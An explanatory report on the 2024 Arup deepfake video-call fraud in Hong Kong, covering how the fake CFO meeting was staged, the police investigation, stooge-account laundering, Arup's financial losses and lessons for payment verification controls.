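# The Arup deepfake video-call fraud in Hong Kong, 2024

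## The fraud of January 2024, step by step

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million, or about £20 million) to fraudsters. The employee sent the money after a video meeting that appeared to include the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Every participant except the employee was a deepfake, meaning video, images or audio made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not.

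Arup has its headquarters in London, and its projects include the Sydney Opera House and Beijing's National Stadium. Prakash (2024) reported in Fortune, in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, that it had over 18,000 employees in 34 offices. The Hong Kong office dates from 1976 and, according to Arup's *Hong Kong* web page, is the firm's largest practice in Asia Pacific. Staff so far from London presumably get many instructions from head office by email and video, so a video call from the chief financial officer may not have seemed odd in itself.

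The call used an old scheme, executive impersonation fraud, in which a criminal poses as a senior manager to get an employee to send company money. In the usual email version, as the security company Trend Micro describes it, the fake boss writes to someone, preferably in the finance department, and orders a confidential transfer. The pretext may be a takeover, the closing of a deal or, on a smaller scale, Christmas presents for the staff. Whatever the pretext, the employee must send the money quickly and tell nobody. This is a form of social engineering, which means getting access or money by deceiving people instead of breaking into computer systems. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the Hong Kong case "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025).

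Fraudsters had already added synthetic voices and faces to the scheme before 2024, generally with one impostor facing one victim. SC Media's *Deepfake video conference convinces employee to send $25M to scammers* describes a 2020 case in which the Hong Kong branch manager of a Japanese company sent US$35 million after a phone call in the cloned voice of the parent company's director. Prakash notes that in 2022 an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance reported that scammers had made a "hologram" of him to get access to project teams. Yang (2024), in *Deepfake video scams prompt police warning*, described a finance employee in the Chinese city of Xi'an who sent 1.86 million yuan (about US$258,000) after a one-to-one video call with someone she took to be her boss. She rang her real boss afterwards, and the police and banks froze the transfer in time to save 1.56 million yuan. The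 Arup employee would have had to doubt a whole group of colleagues at once, rather than a single face and voice.

### From the first message to the call to head office

Kong's *Everyone looked real*, the South China Morning Post's first report of the case, dates the first contact to mid-January. The message appeared to come from Arup's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom and concerned a secret transaction. The employee correctly suspected phishing, in which a scammer's message poses as one from a trusted sender. Chen and Magramo's CNN report, *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call*, says the mention of secrecy raised the suspicion. It cites Baron Chan Shun-ching, the acting senior superintendent who presented the case for the Hong Kong police.

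The fraudsters then invited the employee to a group video meeting. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that they called it an "encrypted trading meeting" and that four to six other people were to attend. Some of the faces on the call resembled headquarters finance staff whom the employee recognised. According to Global News' *Company out $35M after scammers stage video call with deepfake CFO, coworkers*, a few outsiders also appeared. Chan told reporters that the employee put the early doubts aside because the others on the call looked and sounded like real colleagues. In effect, the employee used the meeting to verify the message, but the fraudsters had produced both.

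The supposed chief financial officer did most of the talking, gave instructions for the investment and the transfers, and ended the meeting abruptly. The fraudster then kept sending payment instructions through instant messaging software, according to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong Secretary for Security's written reply to a legislator on 26 June 2024. The reply is the fullest official account of what happened after the meeting.

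The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. The average was about HK$13.3 million (US$1.7 million) per transfer and HK$40 million (US$5.1 million), or three transfers, per account. The police gave only totals, with no breakdown. If the transfers took a week, as most reports say, the employee made about two a day and probably returned to the task several times after the meeting. After the video call had won the employee's trust, the messages kept the payments going.

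The fraud came to light when the employee contacted head office. No published account attributes the discovery to a flaw in the pictures or voices. The police received a report on 29 January. All 15 transfers had gone through by then, according to an Agence France-Presse story in Hong Kong Free Press.

### How the fraudsters staged the meeting

The police concluded that the fraudsters made the deepfake footage of the meeting in advance and played it into the call. According to the government's June reply, they made it from public video clips and voice recordings of the impersonated officer, downloaded from the internet. In February, Chan had told the broadcaster RTHK that he believed the fraudster downloaded videos beforehand and used artificial intelligence to add fake voices.

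Police in neighbouring Macao described the technique in the Macao government's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam*. The scammer takes a real video of the target, alters the lip movements, adds a synthetic voice and plays the result during a video chat. The South China Morning Post editorial *Beware sophisticated deepfake scams* quoted Chan as saying that the software imitated the voices of the targets "reading from a script". In Yang's slightly different account, the fraudsters put the faces of real people onto other footage. Both methods produce a video file, and neither lets the person on the screen reply to anyone.

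That limitation shaped the meeting. The fakes asked the employee for a brief self-introduction, gave their orders, and ended the meeting. The Star (2024), carrying a report by Singapore's Straits Times, quoted Chan as saying that the employee had no other interaction with anyone on the call. The self-introduction made the call feel like a meeting by giving the employee a turn to speak, but it called for no particular answer. A recording could presumably have left a long enough gap and then continued, whatever the employee said.

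Almost anything else the employee said could have exposed the fraud, because a question about the deal or an account number would have met with silence or a line that did not fit. The fraudsters therefore had to prevent questions, and staging a meeting with the employee's apparent superiors made questions much less likely. In a second report by The Standard, Tyler Chan Chi-wing, a senior inspector in the police cybercrime bureau, explained that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates generally do not interrupt them. He added that they say they are busy and leave as soon as they have given their instructions, before the victim can ask for clarification. According to the June reply, the fraudster in this case also ended the meeting "under some pretext".

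The demand for secrecy in the first message had aroused suspicion. Once the meeting had made the deal look real, the same demand probably helped the fraudsters, because an employee who believes a deal is confidential has a reason not to mention it to colleagues.

Because the faces on the call were familiar, the employee had no obvious reason to ask who the other people were. To choose those faces, the fraudsters had to know something about Arup's finance staff and about whom a Hong Kong employee would recognise. Lou Steinberg, founder of the security firm CTM Insights, argued in IT Brew's *$25 million deepfake heist in Hong Kong highlights attackers’ sophistication* (2024) that this research was the sophisticated part, and that people already knew how to make fake video and audio. Steinberg was speaking as an outside expert, not an investigator, but his view fits the police account, in which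 the footage itself had a fairly simple role.

The fraudsters then switched to instant messaging. This let them answer the employee's questions, which the recording could not do, without showing a face or using a voice. By then the employee believed the person sending the messages was the chief financial officer.

A recording can apparently go undetected for some time under these conditions. In May 2024, according to the June reply, a staff member of another multinational company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake chief financial officer and then sent nearly HK$4 million. The police believed that the suspect had also played altered footage in that call.

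### Recorded footage and live face swaps

The fraudsters used recorded video, though many people who hear of the case imagine a live face swap, in which software replaces a speaker's face during the call. An impostor using a live face swap can listen and answer questions, so does not need a script that keeps the victim quiet. A live swap can still be exposed, because the software must find and redraw the face in every frame. Fang Yu, a researcher at the China Computer Federation whom Yang interviewed, suggested asking the other person to wave a hand in front of their face, because the movement disturbs the facial data. Hong Kong police recommend asking the person to turn their head up, down or to the side. Such tests are even easier against a recording, because the figure on the screen could do what was asked only by chance.

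The technology for a live face swap existed in January 2024. IT Brew describes a demonstration at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where Gal Zror of the security company CyberArk impersonated his own chief executive live. Trend Micro still thought a live swap unlikely in this case. Its Chinese-language commentary on the fraud, *深偽 (Deepfake) 詐騙了銀行 2,500 萬美元,接下來呢?*, points out that most tools of the day took about 30 seconds to generate a few sentences of video, too slow for conversation, and guesses that the attackers had prepared a set of clips in advance. That reasoning applies to tools that turn a written script into video, but face-swapping and voice-cloning tools work differently. The case for a recording therefore depends on what the police reported about this meeting, above all the absence of dialogue.

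The evidence that the footage was pre-recorded is fairly good, though not conclusive. Chan said so at the first briefings, and the government repeated the finding in writing more than four months later, but it was still what the police "believed" during an open investigation. The Standard and Global News both reported that the fraudsters also held one-to-one video calls with staff in Hong Kong, and Global News included the employee who paid among those staff. The finding that nobody interacted concerns the group meeting. The police did not explain whether the one-to-one calls used recordings, a live face swap or something else.

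Later retellings differ greatly from this account. Colman, in *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive*, writes that several colleagues joined the call to discuss details and that the employee authorised the transfers after "thorough discussion". According to the official account, no such discussion took place. Colman also writes that the employee found nothing unusual about the call, and he omits the employee's earlier suspicion of phishing. He runs Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, and a fake that can hold a conversation advertises detection software better than a recording that one question would have exposed.

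He also writes that making a "convincing" video deepfake with free software takes 45 minutes. Greig told the World Economic Forum that after the fraud he tried to make a real-time deepfake of himself with open-source software, and that it also took him about 45 minutes. He said the result "wasn't particularly convincing". He was testing what an amateur could do, and his experiment is not evidence of how the fraudsters worked.

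Looser wording also appeared early on. Yang wrote in March 2024 that the employee "interacted" with the fake executives, then reported a few lines later that the fakes avoided extended conversation and only gave orders. In its introduction to the Greig interview, the World Economic Forum described the employee as "talking to" deepfakes. Readers could easily take these phrases to mean a two-way discussion, although they don't necessarily mean that.

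### Where the accounts disagree

The reports differ on several smaller points. Most draw on the same few police briefings, so newspapers often agree only because they heard the same officer.

The first message was probably an email. The Hong Kong government's reply calls it a phishing email, and Global News and SC Media also report an email. RTHK and The Standard mention only a "message". The Macao notice says the invitation to the meeting came by SMS, but it is a weaker source than the Hong Kong government's reply because its English text is a translation from Chinese and the Macao police were passing on another force's case.

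Hong Kong Free Press quoted Chan as saying that the scammers found video and audio of their targets on YouTube. RTHK reported that they built the characters from "genuine online conferences held in the past". The two accounts are compatible if Arup staff had spoken at online events whose recordings were public, and the government's phrase, "online public video clips", fits both. Recordings of private company meetings would be more serious, because someone would have had to obtain them from inside the company. Arup has said that none of its internal systems were compromised, and the police never suggested that the footage came from inside the company.

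Reports disagree on how long the fraud lasted. The Standard reported that the company lost the money "in the space of just one month", but the same article says the employee made the transfers within a week and contacted headquarters a week later. In May the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* also said the transfers took place over a week in January. The Star reported that the employee discovered the deception one week after the first message. The earliest date in any report is mid-January, about two weeks before the police report on 29 January. A week of transfers and another week before the employee contacted headquarters would fit that period, while The Star's version requires a delay of some days between the discovery and the police report. A full month fits only if the fraud began well before mid-January.

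The fraudsters also targeted employees other than the one who paid. The Star and SC Media reported that they approached two or three employees, and SC Media specified that these were in addition to the victim. Global News wrote of "a handful" of others. The Standard reported that the fraudsters told other employees to attend the meeting too, and that colleagues "were also taken in" by messages, emails and one-to-one video calls. If any of them joined a meeting, it was a different one from the meeting the police described, in which the employee who paid was the only real person. The police gave no details of these other approaches, and the government's reply mentions one informant and one loss of about HK$200 million.

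## What Hong Kong police found and did

The employee had made every payment by the time police received the report on 29 January 2024. The Cyber Security and Technology Crime Bureau took the case, and within a week two of its officers, Baron Chan and Tyler Chan, explained the fraud to reporters. Most of the coverage dates from Sunday 4 February, although The Independent's *Fraudsters use deepfake technology to trick employee into paying millions* dates Baron Chan's press conference to Friday 2 February.

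Kong reported that the police publicised the case because Hong Kong had not seen a fraud like it before and because the loss was so large. Baron Chan also wanted to correct the assumption that video scams involve one caller and one victim, and said people now had to be careful even in large meetings (RTHK, 2024). The police did not name the company. Their warning was about the method, so it did not need the name, but for more than three months outsiders could not compare the police account with the company's own.

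Police classed the case as "obtaining property by deception" after an initial investigation, according to Verdict's *Employee sends $25m of company funds after video call*. IBTimes UK's *Deepfake CFO Tricks Remote Worker To Send Them £20m After 'Video Call'* reports the same classification and says officers were trying to trace where the video calls came from. The offence carries up to 10 years in prison, and the separate offence of fraud up to 14, according to the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in October 2025. Both offences apply regardless of the technology used. *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) notes that Hong Kong had no law specifically on deepfakes, and in July 2026 a sub-committee of its Law Reform Commission was still studying whether deepfake-specific offences were needed.

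### The state of the investigation

Police had made no arrests when they briefed the press in February. On 26 June 2024, Tang Ping-keung, the Secretary for Security, said in a written reply to the legislature that the case was "still under Police investigation". This appears to be the most recent official statement on its status.

As of early December 2026, the police do not appear to have announced any arrests or charges, or that any of the money has been frozen or recovered. This does not confirm that the case remains unsolved, because English-language reporters could have missed an announcement made only in Chinese, and banks can freeze an account without telling the press. The press would probably have covered a public trial over such a well-known fraud, but might have missed a partial recovery.

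Tang was answering a legislator who had asked how many deepfake frauds the police knew of. The police had kept separate figures on them since 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. One was the Arup fraud, another involved a ring that took out loans in other people's names, and the third was a second company fraud with a fake finance chief.

Between September 2022 and July 2023, members of the loan ring allegedly stole people's identities and used a face-swapping program to apply for online loans, not to stage meetings. The program was presumably meant to get them through the finance companies' identity checks. The case involved HK$200,000, a thousandth of Arup's loss. The police found the ring through their own intelligence work, in an operation code-named Smashscam. In August 2023 they arrested nine people, including the suspected mastermind, for conspiracy to defraud.

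The second company fraud, the half-hour video conference of May 2024, cost another multinational nearly HK$4 million more than three months after the police had publicised the Arup case. It was much closer to Arup's, and again the fraudster posed as the chief financial officer of a head office in the United Kingdom. According to Lo's *Hong Kong employee tricked into paying out HK$4 million*, the first WhatsApp message came on 20 May, the call took place on Zoom the next day, and the money was supposedly for a new branch. The employee discovered the fraud by checking afterwards. Lo and the police's Facebook post mention several receiving accounts, while Tang wrote of one.

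As of June 2024, the loan ring was the only one of these cases that the police had solved. That October, they broke up a triad-controlled syndicate that used deepfakes in online dating to lure people into cryptocurrency investments. That case involved more than HK$360 million and 27 arrests, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*, a written reply of December 2024. Prosecutions have followed in at least one similar case. The Standard's *Police charge nine more in $34m deepfake crypto scam* reports that 14 people have been charged, including the alleged mastermind and the person in charge of the scam centres.

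The police broke up both the loan ring and the October syndicate through intelligence about gangs they could reach. In the Arup and May 2024 frauds, they started from a victim's report, after the money was gone. No official account places the people behind the Arup call in Hong Kong. Four cases are too few to prove much, but the difference may help explain why the police arrested 27 people in one deepfake fraud and apparently nobody in another.

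### Counting deepfake frauds

The police again counted three deepfake frauds for the whole of 2024, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ11* (February 2025). These were presumably the Arup fraud, the May fraud and the October syndicate. The police recorded 33,903 technology crimes that year, with losses of HK$5.13 billion, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2025). Deepfake frauds therefore made up about one case in 11,000, but Arup's loss alone equals about 4% of the total losses.

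The low count is good evidence that the police were not receiving many deepfake reports, but it does not reliably show how many people encountered a deepfake or lost money to one. The October syndicate had victims in Hong Kong, mainland China and other parts of Asia, yet it counts as one case. A company that fears embarrassment may not go to the police, and a victim who never learns that a voice or face was synthetic will report an ordinary fraud. The police separately counted fake online videos of officials and celebrities. By November 2024 they had found 21, and knew of nobody who had lost money as a direct result.

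Official record-keeping adds to the uncertainty. In *LCQ11* of 15 July 2026, the Hong Kong government answered a question about blackmail with AI-generated material. It said the police kept no breakdown of such cases because AI was a tool, not a category of crime. The answer concerned only blackmail, but it shows how easily statistics can omit the use of a deepfake when police classify cases by offence.

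Chen and Hu cite a report by Sumsub, a company that sells identity verification, which found a tenfold rise in deepfake cases in Hong Kong between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. By contrast, the police received two reports of deepfake fraud in the first five months of 2024. Sumsub probably counts attempts to pass online identity checks with fakes, many of which fail and are never reported to the police. If so, the two sets of figures measure different things and don't contradict each other.

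Later figures don't show a clear trend either. The largest single fraud in Hong Kong in the first nine months of 2025 was a deepfake case in which scammers impersonated an acquaintance of the victim and diverted HK$145 million in virtual assets, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine*. Police recorded no deepfake scams from January to May 2026, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million* (2026), an August repost of a TechRadar story, describes a police warning about a man who lost HK$10 million to AI voice messages that imitated his father. That fraud may have happened after May, or the police may have recorded it under another category. Annual totals are so small that a single case or a change in classification can make deepfake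 fraud appear to rise sharply or disappear.

### Where the money goes

The payments probably gave investigators their best lead, since all 15 left bank records. The police said the money went to five local accounts but did not say who held them. Fraudsters generally receive and move stolen money through accounts that other people have lent, rented or sold to them. These are called stooge accounts in Hong Kong and usually mule accounts elsewhere.

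In a similar fraud in Singapore in March 2025, an employee joined a Zoom meeting with a deepfake of the company's chief executive, and the next day sent over US$499,000 to a local corporate account that the scammers controlled. Over US$494,000 of it was then transferred to bank accounts in Hong Kong. By early April, the Singapore and Hong Kong police had recovered the money, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong police force recover over $670,000 in a scam* (2025). The figure in the title is apparently in Singapore dollars and roughly equals the whole loss.

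The fraudsters who targeted Arup had more time, because the first payments may have been two weeks old when the police heard of them. In two weeks, money can pass through many accounts. Each bank has records only of payments in and out of its own accounts, so the police need one bank's records before they know which bank to ask next. If the money goes abroad, they also need help from a foreign police force. If someone withdraws it as cash or buys cryptocurrency, bank records no longer show where it goes.

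Finding an account holder may not lead to the fraudsters either, because the holder may know only a recruiter. Ma's *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts* reports that the account holders arrested in a January 2026 crackdown were aged 14 to 65 and included students, homemakers, construction workers and security guards. The five accounts in the Arup case received an average of HK$40 million each, which would look odd in a student's account, so the fraudsters may well have used company accounts, as in Singapore. The police have not confirmed this.

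Gangs that steal smaller sums from many people can spread the money more widely. In June 2026 the police arrested 69 people over the suspected laundering of about HK$200 million, almost exactly the amount Arup lost (Yu, 2026, *Hong Kong police arrest 69 over laundering HK$200m from cross-border fraud*). That money came from investment scams with more than 170 victims and had no reported connection with Arup.

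International cooperation often recovers only a small part of the stolen money. FRONTIER+, an anti-fraud network that Hong Kong set up with other police forces in October 2024, carried out its first joint operation in 2025. Its members arrested 1,858 people, froze more than 32,000 bank accounts and intercepted about HK$160 million, roughly a tenth of the losses in the frauds involved.

### Measures against stooge accounts

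Hong Kong has concentrated on these accounts because nearly every kind of fraud depends on them. The government describes its measures as action against fraud in general and does not tie them to the Arup case, and several began before it.

In the first eight months of 2025 the police arrested 4,906 people for fraud and money laundering, about 70% of whom were stooge account holders. Since the end of 2023 the police have asked courts for longer sentences. By August 2025 judges had increased the sentences of 169 account holders by 10% to more than 30%, to terms of 21 to 75 months. The threat of prison may deter people who think they are renting out an account for easy money, but it does less to deter the organisers, who can recruit somebody else.

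Scameter, a police search engine launched in September 2022, lets people look up suspicious payment accounts, telephone numbers and websites. Its mobile version had 1.15 million downloads by the end of 2025. Banks use the same database to warn customers about suspicious accounts, and since December 2024 the warnings have covered online banking and over-the-counter transfers. The warnings depend on someone having already identified the account as suspicious, so an account that criminals recently rented may not be in the database.

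Banks can also warn one another about accounts they connect with suspected financial crime through FINEST, a platform that the police and the banking sector launched in June 2023. When Arup's money moved in January 2024, the platform covered corporate accounts but not personal ones. Since 3 November 2025, the Banking (Amendment) Ordinance 2025 has allowed, but not required, banks to share information about both kinds of account when they suspect crimes such as money laundering. An upgraded FINEST followed on 15 December. The police's Anti-Deception Coordination Centre reports in *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* a "multi-fold" increase in sharing between banks and a planned expansion from 10 banks to all 28 retail banks.

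Police also study payments into known stooge accounts and contact the people sending the money, who often do not yet realise that they are victims. In 2025 they intervened in 4,060 such cases and intercepted HK$480 million. Total fraud losses fell that year from about HK$9.2 billion to HK$8.1 billion, and the police credit the scheme with nearly half of the decline. That share seems too high, because the scheme had already intercepted about HK$186 million in 2024, judging by the growth rate the police give. The extra money intercepted in 2025 therefore explains less than a third of the decline.

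In the largest case in the January 2026 crackdown, criminals posing as the chief executive of a multinational persuaded one of its senior directors to transfer HK$134 million, two-thirds of what Arup lost. Ma's report mentions no deepfake, and the police recorded no deepfake scams that month, though the fraud itself may have happened earlier. If the criminals used only messages or ordinary calls, they obtained a sum comparable to Arup's loss, from a more senior employee, without staging a video meeting. The crackdown covered 69 cases with total losses of more than HK$214 million. The police arrested 71 people on suspicion of laundering money through stooge accounts, not for posing as the chief executive.

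## Arup is named and gives its account, May 2024 to 2025

The Financial Times named Arup as the victim on Friday 17 May 2024. Business Insider's *An engineering giant behind Apple's HQ and the Sydney Opera House lost $25 million* (2024), published the same day, dates the newspaper's report to Friday, and Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong* says the paper "broke the news this morning". Adaptive Security's *U.K. engineering group loses $25M in Hong Kong deepfake video scam* (2024) is dated 16 May, possibly because early morning in London is still the previous evening in the United States.

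The newspaper called the case "one of the world's biggest known deepfake scams". Judging by CFO Dive's summary, it mainly added the company's name and took its details of how the fraud worked from the Hong Kong police, including the message about a "confidential transaction", the video conference and the five bank accounts.

Arup gave several news organisations much the same statement. In Construction Briefing's *Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam*, the firm said it had notified the police in January about "an incident of fraud in Hong Kong" and could not go into details during the investigation. It told CNN, in *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*, that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. It added that the fraud had not affected its financial stability or business operations, or compromised any internal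 systems.

Arup's statement confirmed less than many retellings suggest. In the parts the press quoted, Arup gave no sum, did not mention a group meeting, and did not say whether the images were recorded or live. The evidence for the HK$200 million, the 15 transfers and the fake colleagues on the call was still what the police had said in February.

Rob Greig, the chief information officer, added in a statement that Arup faced regular attacks, including invoice fraud, phishing, fake voices on WhatsApp and deepfakes, and that their number and sophistication had risen sharply in recent months. In an internal memo seen by CNN, Michael Kwok, Arup's East Asia chair, told staff that such attacks were increasing worldwide and that everyone had a duty to stay alert to scammers' techniques. Neither man explained why this attempt had succeeded.

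Kwok's predecessor, Andy Lee, had left the post within weeks of the fraud. He resigned as a director of the parent company, Arup Group Limited, on 24 April 2024, about 12 weeks after the police received the report. Endole, a company-data site, shows that he left the board of Arup's Hong Kong company the same day. Neither record gives a reason, and no published source appears to link his departure to the fraud. The timing alone is weak evidence of a link, particularly as other senior posts changed hands that month. Jerome Frost, for example, succeeded Alan Belfield as group chair after Belfield's five-year term.

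### The fake signatures

Arup gave a little more detail in *Creating Sustainable Futures*, its annual report for the year to 31 March 2024. Frost wrote in his chair's statement that criminals had carried out the fraud in January "using fake voice, signatures and images". Arup's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025) contains the same passage beside the firm's statutory accounts.

The police had described fake messages, faces and voices, but no signatures. Arup's mention of signatures suggests that the fraudsters also forged documents. These could have been payment authorisations, a contract for the supposed secret deal or a confidentiality agreement. Arup has not said which, or whose signatures they were. The word could conceivably refer to the contact details at the foot of an email, but its place between "voice" and "images" makes a copied personal signature more likely.

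Forged documents would help to explain how a single meeting led to 15 large payments. An employee who believes an order may still need paperwork to carry it out, because finance departments normally record why they made a payment and who approved it. A signed form would have met that need and could also have reassured anyone else who looked at the payments. If so, the fraudsters had studied how Arup approved payments as well as how its managers looked and sounded. This is an inference from one word, but the word comes from Arup, which had access to the documents and had investigated the fraud.

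The forged signatures are also evidence against the popular view that the fraud depended entirely on video. Criminals were forging signatures without machine learning long before deepfakes. The police may have left the documents out of their briefings because they wanted to warn the public about fake video meetings, or because they wanted to withhold some evidence.

Frost wrote that the attack had "prompted a thorough review of our governance and processes" and that Arup planned to share what it had learned with clients and others. The firm has not published the review. The board and the trustees had already agreed to review the firm's governance in September 2023, four months before the fraud, so the new board structure of April 2025 was not necessarily a result of the attack.

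Arup's later measures against fraud are more plausibly connected to the events in Hong Kong. In the year to March 2025, according to Arup's *Financial Statements and Reports*, the audit committee was briefed on how to manage fraud risk better, and the board paid particular attention to awareness of fraud, cyber threats and the safe use of AI. The board approved a Fraud Prevention Policy in July 2025. That policy may owe as much to British law as to the events in Hong Kong. From September 2025, large companies could be prosecuted if an employee committed fraud for the company's benefit and the company had no reasonable procedures to prevent it. The Hong Kong fraud was of a different kind, since outsiders committed it against Arup.

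### What the fraud cost

In December 2024, with its results for the year to March, Arup put the fraud and associated costs at £25.4 million, or roughly US$32 million. The fraudsters took US$25.6 million, or about £20 million, which leaves about £5 million in associated costs.

Arup has not broken down that £5 million. It presumably includes fees for the outside experts who, according to the firm's accounts, carried out "a detailed independent investigation", and perhaps legal costs. The cash-flow statement shows that Arup paid out £47.5 million during the year on exceptional items, which are unusual costs or gains that a company shows separately in its accounts. The total charge for these items was £48.6 million. On those figures, Arup had paid at least £4 million of the associated costs by 31 March 2024, two months after the police report.

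The loss was small beside revenue of £2.2 billion, but Arup keeps only a few pence of each pound it earns. The firm announced an operating profit of 3.9% of revenue before profit share, the part of the profit that it distributes to staff. The announcement did not specify whether this was before or after the fraud. The accounts settle the point, because the 3.9% can be reached only by deducting the loss first:

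| Year to 31 March 2024 | £ million | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,202.2 | 100% |
| Operating profit before exceptional items | 107.7 | 4.9% |
| Fraud and associated costs | −25.4 | −1.2% |
| Redundancy costs, less government grants | −23.2 | −1.1% |
| Operating profit | 59.1 | 2.7% |
| Profit share, added back | +27.3 | +1.2% |
| Operating profit before profit share | 86.4 | 3.9% |

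Without the fraud, the margin before profit share would have been about 5.1%. The fraud cost more than that year's redundancies, and slightly more than the £24.4 million profit after tax.

Arup's claim that the fraud did not affect its financial stability is still credible, because the firm could cover the loss without endangering the business. It had net assets of £414.9 million at the end of the year, about 16 times the cost of the fraud, and £182.5 million in cash after overdrafts.

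Arup's staff bore the loss indirectly, because trusts have owned the firm since 1979 for the benefit of current and former employees and there were no outside shareholders. The firm had an average of 17,740 employees that year, so the loss came to about £1,430 each, almost as much as the average profit share of about £1,540. The total profit share rose to £95.9 million the next year, more than three times as much. Arup attributes the weak year to difficult markets and does not connect the small profit share with the fraud, but the fraud cut profit by £25 million, which presumably left less to distribute.

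Arup's *Financial Statements and Reports* show that Ove Arup & Partners Hong Kong Limited had revenue of £293.9 million in the year of the fraud, so the stolen £20 million equalled about 7% of its revenue. The company had only £16.8 million in the bank at the end of the previous financial year, but it could have been able to pay more than that because Arup pools cash across the group. It also recorded a tax credit of £2.4 million, after a charge of £0.35 million the year before. A large loss in Hong Kong could explain the credit, but so could other causes. The company's exceptional items include an £8.0 million write-down of a debt owed by Arup's Shanghai company, but this was for the year before the fraud.

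### Whether the matter is "resolved"

The group's next accounts, which the board approved in October 2025, show no further cost from the fraud. The trade magazine Building reported in *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting* that the incident "had now been resolved". Readers could take this to mean that Arup had recovered the money or that the police had solved the case.

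The note on exceptional items supports neither reading and does not use the word "resolved". In it, Arup describes a fraud by "an external third party" which management believes was "a social engineering led attack". The firm reported the loss to the police, brought in the outside experts, and reviewed its financial controls and records. After the review, management was satisfied that this was "an isolated incident". Arup had thus finished its internal inquiry and expected no further costs large enough to list separately in its accounts. The note does not mention an arrest, a recovery or an insurance payment.

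Arup seems to have recovered little or nothing by March 2025. A large recovery in the year to that month would probably have appeared as a gain among the exceptional items or under other income, and neither contains one. The £25.4 million could already be net of money that a bank had stopped earlier, but it exceeds the amount stolen by £5 million, so any such recovery would make the unexplained costs even larger.

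An insurance claim would be harder to spot. The accounts describe insurance for clients' claims about Arup's work and for directors' liability, but a company would normally claim for stolen money under crime or cyber insurance. Arup counts an insurance payment for a client's claim only once it is virtually certain to receive it. If it treats other claims the same way, a pending one would not show in the figures. The group also owns Fitzroy Insurance Services Limited in Guernsey, which is presumably an in-house insurer. A payment from that company would only move money within the group, unless another insurer covered part of the risk.

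### Greig's lessons and the claim about systems

Greig gave the firm's most detailed public reflection on the fraud in a World Economic Forum interview in February 2025. He preferred the term "technology-enhanced social engineering" because people had been deceived into making payments they thought were genuine. He said it was hardly a cyberattack in the strict sense, since no system had been compromised and no data affected.

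He argued that such frauds are more common than people realise, which fits Arup's stated plan to share its experience, although Arup did not speak publicly about the fraud until a newspaper had identified it. He also said that people rely heavily on what they see and hear, and must start to question it because the new technology exploits that reliance. His own live deepfake was unconvincing, but it showed him how little time and money a first attempt takes, and criminals hoping to steal millions can spend more of both on practice.

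The advice to question what one sees is sound but incomplete, because scepticism helps only if it leads to a check that the fraudster does not control. The Hong Kong employee questioned the first message but then accepted the video meeting as confirmation.

Arup has repeatedly said that its systems were not compromised, which is probably true. In May 2024 the firm said that none had been. Its later accounts are a little more cautious: management "believe" that the systems were not compromised and that nobody gained access to personal or project information. The assurance matters to Arup's clients because they trust the firm with plans for railways, power networks and other infrastructure. An intruder inside its network could have taken those plans, and might have stayed there after the theft.

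But the assurance covers only computers. The fraudsters did not need to break into the payment software, because an employee with legitimate access used it for them. Each of the 15 transfers could have met the software's requirements. Arup's payment process still sent £20 million to criminals over several days, and no check stopped it before the employee contacted head office. If Arup's rules allowed one person to make payments of this size, the rules were too weak. If they required a second person's approval, the fraudsters either deceived that person too or forged the approval, possibly using the fake signatures.

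Arup has not said which of these happened. It called the fraud an "isolated incident", meaning that the review found no similar thefts. The controls may still have been inadequate, because a weak control can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. Arup decided to review its processes and strengthen its management of fraud risk, which suggests that it saw room for improvement there, even though its computers had worked as intended.

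## What the case shows about payment controls

Arup has not published which payment controls its Hong Kong office had in January 2024, or how the fraudsters got past them, so any claim about what would have stopped the fraud is an inference from the few facts that the police and the firm have made public.

### Checks before the money leaves

A call-back check confirms a payment request by contacting the supposed requester on a number or channel already on file. At Arup, the employee would have looked up the chief financial officer's number in the company directory, called it and asked about the deal. The employee has to place the call because a fraudster can imitate a face or voice in a meeting he sets up, but cannot easily answer a call to the real officer's number. London is eight hours behind Hong Kong in January, so a call made at five in the afternoon would have reached London at nine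 in the morning.

The case supports this control more than any other, because contact with head office eventually exposed the fraud. The same contact before the first transfer would probably have saved all the money. This evidence is slightly circular, since a fraud like this rarely comes to light until somebody checks. But it shows that the employee could reach people who knew the deal was false.

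A check offers little protection if the fraudster controls the channel used to make it. AsiaOne's *Business email scam loss surges to over $63m* (2026) describes a petrochemical company in Singapore that received an email on 1 October 2026, apparently from a business partner, with new bank details. The company noticed discrepancies in the payment documents. The scammers then supplied an authorisation letter with the partner's signature and company stamp, and on 13 October the company paid US$12.8 million. The company had reason to suspect the people it was dealing with, but it accepted proof that they supplied. At Arup, the fraudsters also supplied the proof, in the form of a video meeting.

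Current police guidance addresses this mistake. On 2 December 2026, Singapore police warned about business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate colleagues or business partners by email. They had received at least 414 reports since January, with losses of at least S$63.9 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Business Email Compromise Scams* (2026). AsiaOne reports that police advise companies to verify new payment instructions through contact details they already held, never those in the email. Police also advise training new staff, interns and anyone who updates payment details to treat a change of bank account as a warning sign.

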